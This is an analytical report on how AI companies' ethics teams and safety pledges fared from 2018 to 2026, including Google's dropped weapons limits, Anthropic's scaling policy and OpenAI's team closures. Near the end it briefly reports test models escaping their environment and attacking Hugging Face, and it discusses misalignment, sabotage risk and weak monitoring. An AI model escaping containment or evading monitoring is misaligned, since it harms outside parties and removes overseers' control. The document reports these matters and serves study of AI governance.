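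At a 2018 symposium, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston joked that he wanted "to strangle ethics". According to Metcalf and colleagues, he considered ethics open-ended and unaccountable compared with human rights.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use ethics to support self-regulation and to look better than they are, but she warns critics against dismissing ethics altogether. She calls this dismissal "ethics bashing" and argues that it treats ethics as nothing more than the boards and statements that companies produce. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into what people ought to do, and it can be used to judge a company's ethics board as well as its products.

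Bietti is right that critics need ethics themselves. People make an ethical argument when they say that a weather company should stop selling location histories, or that a law would protect users better than a review. But her defence of ethical reasoning doesn't show that companies' ethics programmes work, and someone could accept everything she says and still think most of those programmes should close.

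A more practical defence is that privacy and security also became effective by fitting into companies' routines. Rakova and colleagues summarise research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, which found that privacy officers gained influence when they reported to the board, worked across departments and trained people within each business unit to handle privacy as part of their normal work. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted AI ethics to follow this example. A few worked at companies that already required an assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Most of these interviewees welcomed the process because it caught problems that a busy team would have missed.

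Bamberger and Mulligan also found that broad privacy laws could strengthen the position of privacy officers, because companies relied on their judgement when the law did not list specific requirements. Edelman's earlier research, however, found that vague laws let employers substitute offices and policies for results. The two findings are compatible if vagueness helps only when companies also fear the regulator. American privacy officers could point to the Federal Trade Commission, which takes action against companies for deceiving consumers, and to state laws that required companies to tell customers about lost data.

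AI ethics staff would probably gain more from regulation than from better arguments. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners already use the prospect of new laws to win money and staff for their work. Ali and colleagues cite research finding that even privacy and security depend partly on individual employees who champion them.

Security harms are also easier to treat as business risks than many AI harms. When hackers steal a company's data, the company usually finds out and loses money itself, so describing the harm to customers as a business risk leaves little out. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a thousand applicants, the employer may never notice and may lose almost nothing. An ethics review could still catch this kind of harm, but someone would have to measure it, and the result would have to affect the team's targets.

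## What became of ethics teams and pledges at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders rarely learn what an ethics review changed, but they can see when an AI company rewrites a published pledge or closes a team. These events are a rough test of two of the critics' explanations, absorption and the lack of enforcement. If the critics are right, pledges and teams should last until keeping them would mean losing a contract, delaying a product or falling behind a competitor. A company that kept a pledge in those circumstances would be evidence against them.

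A company may also change a pledge because it has learned something new, so it matters who had the power to make the change and what reason they gave.

### Google's limits on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, after staff protested over Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed seven broad objectives and four kinds of AI it would not build. It ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people; surveillance that violates international norms; and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. But it also said it would adapt its approach over time, and its executives could withdraw any of the limits without approval from a regulator or other outside body.

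In February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with three commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It dropped the explicit limits on weapons and surveillance. It kept a general promise to respect international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks, which roughly covers the other two limits in the old principles.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. They did not mention the two limits Google had removed. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the limits, a spokesperson referred it to the same post.

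Two decisions in 2026 help show what difference the removal made. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. It did so after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had signed a letter asking it to refuse, The Next Web reported in *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government operations, according to The Decoder, and the government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings.

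Google's old principles would probably not have prevented the April agreement. They excluded technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people, and a model that also writes emails and summarises reports doesn't clearly fit that description. Voice-controlled drone swarms fit it much better, yet Google turned them down a year after deleting the exclusion. Its ethics reviewers apparently still had some influence.

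Google employees could still ask their chief executive to refuse the contract, but they no longer had a published promise to cite, so they could not accuse him of breaking the company's own rule on weapons. Competition also weakened their case, because Google would have lost business by refusing and the Pentagon could still have obtained AI elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted similar terms, and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also agreed to them.

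### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy linked particular model abilities to particular safeguards. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause the development and release of its models.

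Anthropic's promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception in a footnote. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

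Anthropic also adjusted the rules when it had to apply them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to protect against.

Another threshold applied to models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model passed it, the company would have to show how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not passed the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to be sure. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

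Some of these changes had reasonable explanations. Anthropic said the longer deadline would avoid rushed tests, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the model had not passed the threshold. But Anthropic set the standard, judged its own compliance and relaxed the standard.

The new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause. Anthropic's chief executive and board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, before changing the policy, but it doesn't need the trust's consent.

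Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in AI safety, and no company alone could achieve some of the safeguards for future models, such as preventing theft by the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

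### When pausing alone would help

Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Whether it would depends on how the other companies respond. Suppose three companies each add 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 9. If one pauses and the others carry on, the total falls to 6. But if the other two take over its customers, speed up and add 5 points each, the total rises to 10.

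In general, if *n* companies each add a risk of *r*, and one company's pause leads each of the others to add a further *x*, the pause reduces the total risk only if:

(*n* − 1) × *x* < *r*

With three companies and a risk of 3 points each, pausing helps if each rival's risk rises by less than 1.5 points.

Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of how much rivals would speed up, and the company acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Rivals might even become safer. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have pushed others to act. Anthropic also had a financial interest in concluding that it should continue.

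The new policy commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, though Anthropic decides whether either applies. One is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The other is when all its main competitors can make such a case and Anthropic can't. In these situations, a delay is least likely to let a more dangerous rival take the lead.

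Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical of the change to Anthropic's policy but came to see it more positively. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many other observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

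The old policy seems to have changed Anthropic's products, so the second conclusion goes too far. The company says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with the policy. These block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic kept them in 2026. It might have built them anyway to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit. Still, this is one of the clearer cases of a written commitment leading to specific engineering work, and the commitment was unusually precise about what the company had to do and when. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and laws in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

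### Ethics researchers at Google and Microsoft

Google's 2018 principles also promised "a commitment to open inquiry". Timnit Gebru, who had earlier proposed datasheets for datasets, was then co-leading the company's AI ethics research team. In late 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from text. Google already used such a model in its search engine.

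Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and said she would arrange a date to leave without one. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

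Outsiders can't determine whether the paper needed more work, but the dispute showed that the managers responsible for Google's AI research could stop a paper criticising a technology the company was developing. The principle of open inquiry gave Gebru no one independent to appeal to.

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, whose job was to help designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At a meeting about that reorganisation, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

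Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time, slightly under 5% of its workforce, so the closure may have been partly ordinary cost-cutting. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams. If so, Microsoft continued its ethics work, but without a group that could help a product team decide what the rules meant for a particular design.

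### Four teams at OpenAI

News reports often describe a series of closed safety teams at OpenAI but differ on which teams they include. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* each name three teams, for a total of four different teams. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

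| Team | Its work | What happened | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | TNW |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 | TNW and CTech |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI dissolved it by February 2026 | CTech |
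| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | OpenAI divided its work in July 2026 but denies disbanding it | TNW and CTech |

OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team specified an amount, which makes it the best example of a pledge that failed when it became expensive. In July 2023 the company promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. Its executives controlled the allocation, and no outsider could check it. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the promised share. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more widely into its research.

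OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker example. OpenAI moved all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission, and said the members would do similar work elsewhere. If that description is accurate, the team had little power to stop a product, and closing it did little to weaken oversight.

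Reports conflict on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. That month OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of the month. A spokesperson told TNW that it had not, and that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams.

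OpenAI divided up its Preparedness team a few weeks after disclosing that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The team had existed to identify such dangers, but OpenAI still acted on one after dividing it up. In August, the company slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a level it classed as critical. OpenAI has not said who made the decision to slow development.

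*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports Ebrahim's finding that OpenAI's 2022 tax form described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its 2024 form omitted "safely". He sees this as a sign that profits now matter more to the company than safety. The change is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI's 2018 charter already described the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 form, without "safely".

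Ebrahim also describes a safeguard that OpenAI's executives presumably can't drop as freely as Google dropped its limits. In October 2025, as a condition of becoming a more conventional business, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement gives a safety committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation powers that could include halting a release. Ebrahim sees a weakness in the arrangement because all but one of the directors sit on the boards of both the foundation and the business it is supposed to oversee.

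### Whether dividing the work weakens it

When companies close an ethics or safety team, they often say they are spreading its work more widely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes in 2026 would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. The argument is a serious one because, as TNW points out, a central team can end up filing warnings instead of acting on them, and it may know less about a model than the engineers building it. A similar approach helped privacy officers, who gained influence partly by training people within each business unit.

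Victor Frimpong argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that Google weakened the authority of ethical oversight by dividing it among the engineering, policy, legal, product and research departments, and that this made disputes over development harder to resolve.

The two views are compatible if the benefit depends on what each department's specialist can do. A biologist on a model team may be more effective than a central office that can only give advice if she can stop a release and her pay and promotion don't depend on the release date. She may be less effective if she reports to the manager responsible for launching the model. OpenAI's arrangement falls between these cases, since its specialists share a head of safety but safety as a whole is now part of the research organisation. TNW adds the concern that no single team now sees all the risks together. The cybersecurity specialist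 and the biologist might each accept a model that is dangerous because of how its abilities combine.

### Frimpong's idea of ethics suppression

Frimpong calls it "ethics suppression" when a company's formal ethical oversight has little practical effect on its decisions. The idea overlaps with decoupling and, unlike ethics washing, concerns what happens inside a company. It adds an explanation based on competition. As companies race to release products, reviewers have less time, fewer ways to get senior managers to act on their concerns, and less authority to change a decision. This can happen without anyone rejecting ethics, and it can reverse if competition eases or regulators become stricter.

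The explanation fits several of these cases. The Microsoft executive talked about getting models to customers quickly, Google mentioned global competition in its announcement, and Anthropic said openly that it would not bind itself while its rivals were not bound.

Frimpong's evidence can't show that competition kept oversight from lasting. He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, journalism and academic work, and coded all of it himself. He chose only companies that faced strong competition and already had a documented controversy or dispute, so he could not test whether oversight lasts longer where competition is weaker. He acknowledges that public documents don't reveal how the companies made their decisions, and he presents his framework as a basis for further research.

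His account of Microsoft, for example, omits the 2023 layoffs, which are the most direct evidence of lost oversight there. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI and treated it as a case of relatively mature governance under strain. A researcher with access to internal records could count how often reviewers asked for changes, and how often they got them, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 intensified the competition.

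### Promises that companies kept at a cost

Three days after Anthropic's new policy took effect, the US government penalised the company for keeping a different promise, its limits on military use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The government also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court.

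Anthropic kept this promise but gave up its promise to pause, although both had become expensive. The reason may be that the two promises work differently. By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic could keep its own models out of mass surveillance whatever its competitors did. Pausing could reduce the danger from AI as a whole only if competitors did not take Anthropic's place. If that is right, competition most weakens promises whose benefits depend on other companies. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic with customers and employees. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

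Anthropic's limits also did not rule out all weapons work. During the negotiations, the company had entered the drone contest that Google withdrew from, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). A swarm that a person directs by voice might not count as fully autonomous, so the bid did not necessarily contradict Anthropic's limits.

Companies have also let outsiders examine some of their claims about safety. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must get an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request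 a review and has had to approve the reviewer.

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what people want. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

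The review is good evidence that outside scrutiny of AI companies can be more than show. METR saw material that the public could not, and it openly criticised Anthropic's evidence even though it agreed with the overall conclusion. But METR could only check the claim and had no power to impose consequences, so the review falls short of enforcement. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They need the board's approval if their case depends largely on competitors' models being just as dangerous.

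### Which events become news

These cases are not a representative sample, because reporters have little reason to cover an ethics team that continues as usual. Microsoft and OpenAI closed up to five teams between them, but the share of the industry's ethics teams this represents is unknown, since nobody publishes a list of those that still exist.

The number of closures also depends on which team names are counted. Wilfley and colleagues found that by July 2025 OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" or a variant in the text. Counting only ethics teams gives few closures at OpenAI, while including safety teams gives several. These teams also did different work. Gebru studied bias in language models, while the Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks, so the closure of one kind of team doesn't show what happened to the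 other kind of work.

Some omissions make companies look better than they are. Companies usually announce new principles and teams, but they may not announce decisions their employees would oppose. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the classified contract because Google had never clearly told them. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) had meanwhile described how the company was applying its AI principles to its products.

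Companies also leave some successes unannounced. Google withdrew from the drone contest after an ethics review, but it never announced the review and told the government that it lacked the resources to continue. The public learned of the review more than two months later, only because Bloomberg's reporters had seen internal records.
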